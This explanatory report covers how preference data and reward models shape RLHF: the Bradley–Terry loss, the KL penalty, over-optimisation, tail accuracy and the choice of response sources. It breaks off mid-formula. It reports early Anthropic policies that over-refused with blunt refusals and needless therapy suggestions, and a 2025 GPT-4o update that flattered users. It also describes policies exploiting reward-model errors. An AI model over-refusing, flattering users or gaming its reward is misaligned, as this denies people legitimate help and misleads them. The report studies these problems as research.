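# How sampling and iterative collection shape preference data for reward models

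## Preference data, reward models and the training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers use it to teach qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as clarity, tact or the right amount of detail. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, whose release in late 2022 made the method famous. It has since become a standard part of post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant.

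The loop starts with a model that can already answer questions because developers have fine-tuned it on example answers. This model is the first version of the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained. Developers collect comparisons by having models write two responses to the same prompt and a person mark the better one. They then use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. Finally, they train the policy to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set this pattern in 2022, used about 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

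Annotators are asked to compare answers, rather than write good ones for the model to copy, because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one for both people and AI models.

### What one comparison contains

A comparison consists of one prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the better response. A person called an annotator supplies the label, though an AI model can do this instead.

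In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's statistics, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many different models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label does not record why. That answer is more up to date, but also longer, more polite and more hedged. Fitting a reward model to this pair alone cannot identify which of those differences led to the preference.

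On many collection forms, annotators also rate how strong their preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually keep only the choice of response. The chosen response is only better than the other, so both may be wrong. Lambert points out that models can still learn from such a pair if the annotator labelled it well.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Developers usually build a reward model out of an existing language model. They remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number, the score. Annotators never supply scores, however, only choices, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

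P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference, or margin, is 1.0. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the probability that A is preferred is about 1/1.37, or 73%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that its predicted probabilities fit the labels. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

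loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and training minimises its average over the whole dataset. The loss is small when the model already scored the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it had them the wrong way round.

| Margin (A minus B) | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
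| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The margin represents how reliably annotators choose one response over the other, so a large margin need not mean a large difference in value. If 73 of every 100 annotators choose A over B, the loss is smallest at a margin of about 1.0, whether A is vastly more useful than B or just slightly but visibly neater.

Scores are also meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the prediction at 73%. The added constant can differ between prompts without changing any prediction, because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore can't show that a poem scored 2.0 is better than a piece of code scored 1.5.

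Liu and colleagues work through the simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of features of the response. Fitting the reward model then amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, so the data can determine a feature's weight only if that feature differs between the responses in at least some pairs. If both responses in every pair cite their sources equally well, the comparisons provide no information about how much weight good citation should get. The reward model will still score a response full of invented sources, but that score won't reflect any annotator's judgment about sources.

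### Training the policy, and the KL penalty

With the reward model in hand, developers give the policy a large set of prompts. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity it maximises is

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

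The reference is usually the fine-tuned model that training started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution of responses has moved from another, and β is a number the developer picks to set the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

where the sum runs over all possible responses y, P is the policy and Q is the reference. The unit is the nat. If the two distributions are identical, the divergence is zero. If the reference splits its answers evenly between two responses and the policy now writes the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats.

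KL divergence from the reference policy penalizes adding new behavior more than dropping old behavior. If the reference splits its output evenly between two responses, a policy that drops one of them has moved only 0.69 nats. A policy that gives half its output to a response the reference would write once in a million tries has moved about 6.2 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that the penalty strongly discourages a policy from doing what the base policy never does, but does not force it to keep doing everything the base policy does.

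The optimal policy under this objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference writes the two responses with scores 2.0 and 1.0 equally often, then with β = 1 the optimal policy writes the first one 73% of the time, which happens to match the annotators' rate of preference. With β = 0.1, the odds become e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. The lower β turns a fairly mild preference into a near certainty, and it would do the same to a margin of that size that the reward model had got wrong.

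### Where the scores are least tested

In the standard set-up, the reward model learns from comparisons of responses that the starting model wrote, and reinforcement learning then changes what the policy writes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the scores guiding the policy's training become inaccurate because its responses look less and less like those in the reward model's training data.

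A trained policy can mostly produce a kind of answer for which the reward model had very few labels. As a hypothetical example, suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 tries. A dataset of 50,000 comparisons contains 100,000 responses, so about ten of them are of that kind. If the reward model scores this kind of answer 1.0 above everything else and β = 0.1, the formula above gives it about 69% of the policy's output, even though the dataset has only about ten labels for it.

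Ackermann and colleagues argue that more comparisons from the starting model would not fix this, even if the data were unlimited. They reason that a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, so the best fit for the starting model's responses is generally not the best fit for the later policy's responses. The argument depends on that premise. With unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to match human preferences exactly would avoid the problem, though with only ten labels its predictions would still be unreliable.

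On-policy responses are those written by the policy in training, and off-policy responses come from any other source. Lambert notes that in reinforcement learning "on-policy" strictly refers to the most recent version of the policy, but that people use it more loosely for preference data, to cover responses from the same family of models. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, classes RLHF as on-policy learning because each update uses fresh responses from the current policy. The reward model that scores those responses, however, learned from older ones, which are off-policy by then. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes the resulting loss of accuracy as a common problem, and reports faster training when the reward model keeps adapting to the current policy's responses.

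The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, but this takes time and money. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old comparisons, giving each one more weight if its two responses have become more likely under the current policy. A pair whose responses have each become three times as likely gets nine times the weight. They report better results than standard methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks, without collecting new labels. However, reweighting adds no new preference information, and their error bound grows with the largest weight, so the guarantee is weakest when the policy has changed most.

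Drift does not make every reward unreliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a frozen AI judge whose confidence had been calibrated on answers from four other models. The researchers used this judge to train Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and checked all 25,600 samples in each run against an answer key. The judge's average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. This is encouraging evidence that a reward can carry over to a new policy, but the policy was small and the questions had definite right answers. It is weaker evidence about reward models fitted to comparisons of tone or helpfulness.

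### Over-optimisation

A policy is over-optimised when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. Measuring this directly would require human judgments throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a simulation instead. A large "gold" reward model labelled the comparisons in place of humans. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. Lambert summarises the results in *Lecture 9* of his course on the subject. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the smaller ones had between 3 million and 3 billion. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell. With the larger of these smaller models, the gold score peaked later and fell more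 gradually. The pattern appeared with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

Anthropic, which called reward models "preference models," ran a version with real human labels in 2022. Its researchers split their comparisons in half, fitted one model to each half, and trained a policy against the first model. According to Lambert, after roughly 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the first model no longer meant higher scores from the second. This kind of check detects errors peculiar to one half of the data, but not a bias that all the annotators share.

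Researchers disagree about what over-optimisation is. Ackermann and colleagues analyse it as distribution shift, in which a reward model fails on unfamiliar responses. Lambert calls it a measurement problem, because the score doesn't quite capture what people want even on familiar responses. Both can be true of the same training run, but they call for different fixes. New samples help when the reward model has not seen the relevant responses, but do little when the people labelling them prefer the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse nearly anything they said, then withdrew it within days. Lambert, drawing on OpenAI's published post-mortem, reports that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards, and that users in trials preferred the new model. New comparisons from those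 same users would probably have rewarded more flattery.

### Where comparisons are still used

Preference comparisons no longer dominate post-training as they did in 2023. Lambert places most current innovation in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says preferences are for cases with no right answer, such as judging which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder.

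In practice, developers combine preference data with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in late 2024, used about a million preference pairs, then a short stage of training with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that popularised verifiable rewards in 2025, finished training with a stage that combined them with reward models for general preferences.

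Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy on comparisons without a reward model. Whether a reward model is needed seems to depend on the set-up. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), whose algorithm alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, reports that every variant its researchers tried without a reward model fell short. That result covers only one team's variants, but *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also describes Bradley–Terry reward models as still standard in RLHF.

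AI models have taken over part of the judging. A developer can prompt a language model to compare two responses, or to grade one against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. Lambert reports that such judges still tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Many teams use them anyway, often to label comparisons cheaply. The leading laboratories have not made public how they divide the work between people and AI models. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released both all of its human preference data and the methods they used to collect it.

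## Why a reward model must tell very good responses apart

Comparisons cost money, so anyone collecting them has to decide which differences between responses are worth measuring. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for concentrating on the best responses instead of spreading the effort evenly over bad, middling and good ones. A heavily trained policy writes almost only responses that the reward model scores near the top, so scoring errors there do far more damage than errors elsewhere. They call this region the high-reward tail. This report uses the term "high-score tail" for the small share of responses that rank near the top in quality for a prompt.

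### The tail theorem

The argument is about the optimal policy from the previous section, which multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by e^(score/β). Every response has a true reward, which nobody can observe, and a score from the reward model. Zhang and colleagues make two assumptions about these rewards and scores.

- The true rewards of the starting model's responses run evenly from 0 to 1. A true reward is then a percentile: a response at 0.8 is better than 80% of what the starting model writes. The trained policy's average true reward is also its win rate, the probability that its response beats one from the starting model.
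- The reward model's score depends only on the true reward, and the scores also run evenly from 0 to 1. The reward model may put responses in the wrong order, but it gives high, middling and low scores exactly as often as a perfect one would.

Under these assumptions the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is

KL = ((1/β − 1)e^(1/β) + 1) / (e^(1/β) − 1) − ln(β(e^(1/β) − 1))

For small β this is close to ln(1/β) − 1. The formula contains nothing about the reward model's errors, so a good and a bad reward model move the policy equally far at the same β. Only the win rate differs:

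win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

Here u is a score, and q(u) is the true reward of the responses that get that score. The win rate is a weighted average of q(u), and the weight grows exponentially with the score. At β = 0.02, the KL divergence is about 2.9 nats and the weight is e^(50u). A response scored 1.0 counts about 148 times as much as one scored 0.9, and about 72 billion times as much as one scored 0.5. The top-scoring 2% of responses receive 63% of the total weight, and the top 10% receive 99%.

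The table applies the formula to three reward models. One is correct, one reverses the order of the best 40% of responses, and one reverses the order of the worst 40%.

| β | KL (nats) | Win rate, correct | Win rate, best 40% reversed | Win rate, worst 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

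When the reward model ranks the best 40% of responses in reverse order, responses at the 60th percentile get the highest scores and the very best get 0.6. At β = 0.02, the policy mostly writes responses from just above the 60th percentile, which gives a win rate of 0.62. Reversing the worst 40% instead makes no visible difference, because the policy's total probability of writing any of those responses is about one ten-trillionth.

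The column for the best 40% also rises to about 0.70 and then falls as β shrinks, while the policy's average score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same pattern of over-optimisation in their simulations. Ordering only the very best responses correctly is nearly enough. If a reward model orders the best 10% correctly and reverses everything below, the win rate at β = 0.02 is still 0.97.

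### How far the theorem reaches

How much the tail dominates depends on how hard the developer optimises. In the first row of the table, where the policy has barely moved, reversing the best responses does about as much harm as reversing the worst. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, observed something similar in real training runs. They edited the reward model partway through training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and measured how features such as headings, list markers and length changed. Each feature changed in line with the covariance between that feature and the change in score, calculated over the policy's good and bad responses to the same prompt.

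Their early measurements were also a poor guide to later ones, so a reward model that looks fine in a short run may not be fine in a long one. Over the first 30 steps, they could rank the edits almost perfectly by how much each would widen the gap between the reward model's score and a stronger judge's score. By step 200, the ranking of their controlled edits had reversed, although three ordinary upgrades of the reward model kept their order.

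The theorem also assumes that training reaches the optimal policy. When Wang and colleagues varied β, the policy's response levelled off at about half of what the optimal policy's formula implies. In one experiment, the long-run response to a feature's higher score was consistent with an extra, hidden penalty equivalent to raising β by 0.003 to 0.007. If that explanation holds more generally, the exponential weighting still applies, but with a larger β than the developer set, so the policy concentrates less on the top scores.

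"Errors at the top" also include bad responses that get top scores, because the weight in the formula depends on the reward model's score. Suppose a reward model orders all responses correctly except that it swaps the best 2% with the worst 2%. At β = 0.02 the win rate is 0.36, much worse than the 0.62 from reversing the entire top 40%. A reward model therefore has to order the good responses correctly and also keep bad ones out of the top. Data made up only of excellent responses would teach it little about the latter.

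Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found such an error in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), when they tested their reward model on a question about how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the writer admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was a fluent explanation that gave the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the fluent answer much higher. The test was unusual because people had written both answers, while the reward model had trained only on text from language models. It still shows that polished writing can get a wrong answer the top score.

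There are also tasks where accuracy on middling responses matters more, which "Choosing which two responses to compare" takes up.

### Why good responses are hard to tell apart

Bai and colleagues measured how well their final reward model predicted annotators' choices on three sets of held-out comparisons, collected as described under "Collecting new comparisons as the model improves". The model was right 74% of the time on responses from the initial models, 70% on responses chosen by best-of-N sampling, and 67% on responses from RLHF-trained models. Response quality, as scored by the reward model itself, rose from each set to the next. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by nearly a third, from 24 percentage points to 17.

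In another test they kept only the comparisons in which both responses scored above a threshold, and then raised the threshold. Accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They give three explanations, which probably all apply at once:

- Telling sophisticated responses apart may simply be a harder task that needs a more capable reward model.
- Very good responses were rare in the dataset, so the reward model had few examples to learn from.
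- Two responses that both score highly tend to have similar scores, which makes them harder to separate than a random pair.

The test doesn't show how much each cause contributes, which matters to anyone deciding what data to collect. A larger reward model would help if the current one isn't capable enough, and more comparisons of very good responses would help if there are too few. Both remedies bring slow gains, since accuracy in their experiments rose roughly with the logarithm of model size and of dataset size. If the pairs are too close, neither remedy can raise accuracy much, because the annotators disagree about which response is better.

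Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a perfect reward model can predict the label on a pair with probability at most σ(margin). If every pair had the same margin, the best achievable accuracy would be 74% at a margin of 1.05 and 67% at 0.71. A modest narrowing of the typical margin could therefore produce the whole decline without the reward model getting any worse. Noisy labels also lower the best achievable accuracy. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who labelled the data agreed on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons.

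Close pairs are also harder for reward models to judge outside text. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025), a study of reward models that judge speech quality, sorted pairs of recordings by the difference in their average listener ratings. It reports that even the best-performing model was wrong at least 40% of the time on the closest pairs, and that errors became much rarer as the difference grew.

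Reward models have improved greatly since 2022, but mostly on easier comparisons. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the best now agree with annotated preferences 94% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, and 84% on its successor, RewardBench 2. Scores are much lower on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark whose responses differ in style but not in correctness. The best of 24 recent reward models picked the right response 70% of the time from a pair, but only 49% from a larger set. These responses are similar rather than especially good, so the benchmark is better evidence about close pairs than about the high-score tail. The two problems often occur together, because when two answers are both correct and complete, much of the remaining difference is style.

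### What a close pair costs to label

Close pairs also need more labels. The table shows how many labels it takes for the majority to favour the higher-scoring response 95% of the time, assuming each label is an independent draw with the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives.

| True score gap | Chance that one label favours the better response | Labels needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 3 |
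| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 45 |
| 0.2 | 55% | about 270 |

For small gaps, the number of labels needed per pair is roughly 10.8 divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels. Settling one pair with a gap of 0.2 takes as many labels as settling 90 pairs with a gap of 2.

This is what it takes to settle one pair in isolation, which reward models don't usually need to do because training pools evidence across pairs. If clearer explanations win slightly more often in thousands of different comparisons, a reward model can learn to score clarity higher even though no single pair has a certain label. But pooling works only when the pairs share a difference that the reward model can detect, and a subtle error in a legal argument may have little in common with a subtle error in a recipe. Extra labels, whether on the same pair or on new ones, reduce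 random noise but not a bias that the annotators share.

One way to avoid these difficulties is to drop the hard comparisons. Bai and colleagues asked annotators how strong each preference was and discarded comparisons marked with the weakest option, which probably made the remaining labels cleaner. But if very good responses tend to be close in quality, this filter would have disproportionately removed the comparisons that are most valuable according to the tail theorem.

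### A dataset with no good refusals

In the same project, Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the harmlessness data lacked the top of the range altogether. Annotators picked the better reply at each turn for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the *more* harmful reply, so that they could fully explore its weaknesses.

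Asking annotators to pick the more harmful reply loses no information on a single pair, since it also identifies the less harmful one. But the conversation then continued from the reply they picked, so each choice steered it further towards bad behaviour. Beyond the first turn, the data contained no examples of sophisticated responses to harmful requests, so the reward model learned what to avoid but very little about what to do instead.

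A policy could score well on harmlessness with a blunt refusal. Saying "I can't answer that" only requires recognising that a request is harmful, which is much easier than being helpful. Early policies were too cautious, and some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues compared the policy's scores with those in the training data and found that its harmlessness scores were at the upper edge of the harmlessness data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the range of the helpfulness data. They concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

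The team wanted a policy that could act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. More comparisons of the same kind would not have produced one, because if annotators count a flat refusal as the least harmful reply possible, the reward model will not learn to prefer a thoughtful explanation. The team partly addressed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have annotators choose the best reply in future. In early trials of that approach, annotators found it confusing to provoke harm while rewarding the least harmful answer, and made mistakes.

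This is an example of the tail problem, but the instructions caused it as much as the sampling did. Annotators need to be shown better responses and to look for what makes them better.

### Is accuracy enough?

A reward model's accuracy is how often it puts two responses in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that even perfect accuracy does not guarantee a good policy. A reward model can order every response correctly and still give nearly identical scores to everything the policy is likely to write. Reinforcement learning then has almost no score differences to learn from, so the policy barely changes.

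They measure this with reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. For a simplified kind of policy, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong.

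The construction behind that last result is consistent with the tail theorem, even though the result seems to contradict it. The inaccurate reward model correctly scores one very good response far above anything else, but it puts the rest in almost entirely the wrong order. Training then moves quickly towards that one response.

In experiments closer to ordinary practice, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a public reward model as the source of true reward. They built five imperfect reward models, whose accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses ranged from 59% to 66%. They made another by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order, which left it perfectly accurate but with a reward variance of 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. True reward improved significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate model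 than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the correlation with improvement in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The exact correlations should be treated with caution because there were so few reward models, and one was built to break the link with accuracy.

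The advantage of high variance was also temporary. When training continued, true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. In best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

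Zhang and colleagues study how good the policy is once training has moved it a given distance, while Razin and colleagues study how long training takes to improve it. The tail theorem doesn't address speed because it assumes that all reward models have the same even spread of scores, and therefore the same reward variance, 1/12, on the starting model's responses. The concern about variance may even strengthen the case for telling very good responses apart. As the policy improves, it writes more very good responses, and a reward model that can't separate them will give them nearly equal scores. This would slow training as well as misdirect it.

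A reward model's accuracy also depends on the prompts and responses it is tested on, so a high score on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence of its accuracy during policy training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much worse at predicting which reward model would produce the better policy than accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set. In its experiments, accuracy on the benchmark was negatively correlated with policy improvement. Ackermann and colleagues found in a small simulation that the reward model's accuracy dropped quickly as the policy drifted from its starting point.

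### When there is nothing to tell apart

Higher variance is not always an improvement, because many prompts have several equally good answers. Viswanathan and colleagues asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles that year. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8. The two correct answers were further apart than either was from the wrong one, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to favour some winners over others for no good reason.

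They argue that variance helps when it comes from real differences in quality and hurts when it separates equally good responses. The tail theorem cannot capture this error because it assumes that the score depends only on true reward, so equally good responses get equal scores.

Ordinary accuracy tests also mostly miss cases where a reward model scores equally good responses differently, since they usually assume that one response is better. Viswanathan and colleagues give the example of a reward model that never misorders two responses of different quality but adds a little bias to each score. Even if gaps smaller than a tenth of a quality level count as ties, the model gives different scores to equally good responses 81% of the time.

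Their remedy is to group similar scores. They run the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off, measure how much its scores fluctuate, and use this to sort responses into groups that receive the same reward. In training runs tested on instruction following and mathematics, the grouped scores were never significantly worse than the originals and were often much better. Those tests mostly have answers that a program can check, so many responses really are equally good. Grouping may help less on open-ended writing, because it makes it harder to separate better responses from worse ones, and the small differences between very good responses are the easiest to lose.

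## Choosing the models that write the responses

It is most important for a reward model to tell very good responses apart, but the starting model rarely writes them. Two independent responses from it are both in its top 10% only 1% of the time, so a batch of 5,000 comparisons contains about 50 such pairs. A stronger model could fill the whole batch with responses of that quality. However, its responses also differ from the policy's in ways unrelated to quality, and a reward model may learn those differences instead.

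### Five sources for one batch

The current policy is the obvious source, because the reward model will score its responses next. Comparisons between those responses cover the mistakes the policy makes, roughly as often as it makes them. But they contain no information about habits that all its responses share, such as opening every answer by praising the question. Two responses from one model also tend to be similar, so something trivial, such as a small difference in length, can decide the label.

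Developers can also use snapshots, which are copies of the policy saved at different points in training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts responses from a recent snapshot as on-policy, like those from the policy itself. Using several snapshots gives more variety than using one, and pairing an early snapshot with a late one usually gives annotators a clearer difference to judge. However, later snapshots may also have picked up habits that training rewarded, such as longer answers or more headings. Because these habits appear alongside the improvement, a reward model can learn to favor them and so reinforce them. Taking both responses in a pair from the same snapshot avoids this but makes the responses more similar.

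Stronger models supply high-scoring responses that the policy can't produce. However, the reward model may learn to reward a stronger model's style, and this risk is greatest when a comparison pairs that model's response with the policy's. Suppose the stronger model wins 90% of such comparisons. A reward model that had learned only to recognise the stronger model's style would predict 90% of the labels correctly, and under the Bradley–Terry model the best-fitting margin for that style is ln 9, or about 2.2. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would then favour a response in that style over an otherwise identical one by about 3.5 billion to one. Taking both responses from the stronger model removes this cue, but the data may contain few of the policy's own mistakes.

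A mixed pool takes responses from many models. UltraFeedback, a widely used public example, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, written by various models and scored by GPT-4. Its pairs differ in many ways at once, which lets a reward model learn about many features. Variety also weakens, but doesn't remove, the link between any one model's style and winning. If the better models in the pool also write longer answers, length will still be confounded with quality. Pools also become outdated, because a new policy may never make the mistakes that decided many of the old comparisons.

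Human editing produces the most focused comparisons. An annotator fixes what is wrong with one of the policy's responses, so the original and edited versions differ in little except the fix. That avoids much of the ambiguity in the PRISM example about South Africa's president. Editing can also produce responses that the policy would never write. But if the edited version always counts as the better one, any feature that marks a response as edited predicts the label perfectly. The Bradley–Terry loss then keeps falling as the reward model puts more weight on that feature, and no finite weight minimizes it. If editors mostly add text, that feature is length. If other annotators compared the two versions without knowing which one was edited, they could at least choose the original when the edit was bad.

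### When the policy's own responses work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of a policy's own responses with a mixed pool in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained policies with DPO, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The off-policy data was UltraFeedback, with the top-scoring response to each prompt paired with a random one of the other three. For the on-policy data, the current policy wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both sets, so the labels reflected the same preferences.

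Sun and colleagues trained each policy for two iterations, in all four possible orders of pool and on-policy data, and measured its win rate against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0. This benchmark has 805 prompts, uses a GPT-4 model as the judge, and corrects for length. Each row of the table is one starting point, and the last column shows how often PairRM preferred the policy's responses to the pool's before that iteration.

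| Starting point | Win rate before | After training on the pool | After training on its own responses | Share won against the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 0.62 |
| Llama-3, already trained on the pool | 27.7% | 27.8% | 40.6% | 0.66 |
| Llama-3, already trained on its own responses | 34.0% | 36.4% | 44.5% | 0.69 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 0.40 |
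| Zephyr, already trained on the pool | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 0.66 |
| Zephyr, already trained on its own responses | 13.7% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 0.23 |
| Phi-2, already trained on the pool | 6.0% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 0.25 |
| Phi-2, already trained on its own responses | 4.2% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 0.23 |

Llama-3, which Meta had already trained with RLHF, gained far more from its own responses every time. Zephyr, which had been trained only on example conversations, at first gained 12.7 points from the pool and 5.6 from its own responses. After one iteration on the pool, it gained 3.0 points from more pool data and 12.5 from its own responses. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, never did better when trained on its own responses and twice got worse.

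Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the preference injection stage, the policy performs poorly. It reflects little of what the labeller prefers and rarely produces a response the labeller would rate highly, so it learns most from varied comparisons. Once the policy roughly reflects those preferences, it enters the preference fine-tuning stage and gains more from high-quality responses.

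To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of who wrote the responses, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These responses were off-policy for Zephyr and better than the pool's, since a GPT-4 judge preferred them to the pool's chosen responses about 59% of the time after correcting for length. But the two responses in each pair were very similar, as measured by the gap between Zephyr's log-probabilities for them. At the start, Llama's pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses did and less than half as much as the pool did. After an iteration on the pool, Llama's pairs raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the pool and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. So variety seems to matter more for a weak policy and quality for a stronger one. The remaining gap of about four points between Llama's pairs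 and Zephyr's own could be an advantage of on-policy data as such, or Zephyr's responses may have suited PairRM better by then.

The last column of the table shows the results of their test for which stage a policy is in. For each of 2,000 prompts, PairRM compares each of two responses from the policy with each of two from the pool. A policy that wins more than half of all the comparisons is predicted to gain more from training on its own responses, and any other policy from training on the pool. They estimate that the test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training. The prediction was wrong once in the table, when Zephyr scored 0.58 after training on its own responses but then gained more from the pool.

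The test amounts to using whichever source the labeller prefers. It also inherits the labeller's biases, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, so a policy can pass by learning to produce responses that PairRM rates highly but people dislike. The evidence for the early stage comes mainly from Zephyr. Phi-2's first gain from the pool was 0.2 points, which could be chance, since the sampling error on a win rate near 6% is roughly 0.8 points with 805 test prompts. Two other models fit the pattern only loosely. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 5.4% to 7.2% with the pool and fell to 4.9% with its own responses, while Pythia-6.9B at first got worse with both.

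They repeated the main experiment with SLiC-HF, another method that trains directly on comparisons. The results were mostly similar, but Llama-3's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when its training data switched from the pool to its own responses, an order that had worked well with DPO. They suspect that a difference between SLiC-HF and DPO caused the drop. Changing the source of the data partway through training can evidently reduce performance sharply for reasons that the two stages don't explain.

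A newer experiment also favours on-policy data. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, researchers used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B on responses from aya-3B. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often barely changed or fell slightly, whereas training on EuroLLM's own responses had produced gains in 10 of 14 settings. The researchers conclude that which model wrote the responses matters, rather than how good they are. That may be too strong, since aya-3B has a third as many parameters as EuroLLM-9B and its responses may also have been weaker.

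All these experiments trained the policy directly, so they are indirect evidence about reward models. DPO uses the logistic loss from the first section, but in place of a reward model's score it puts

β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

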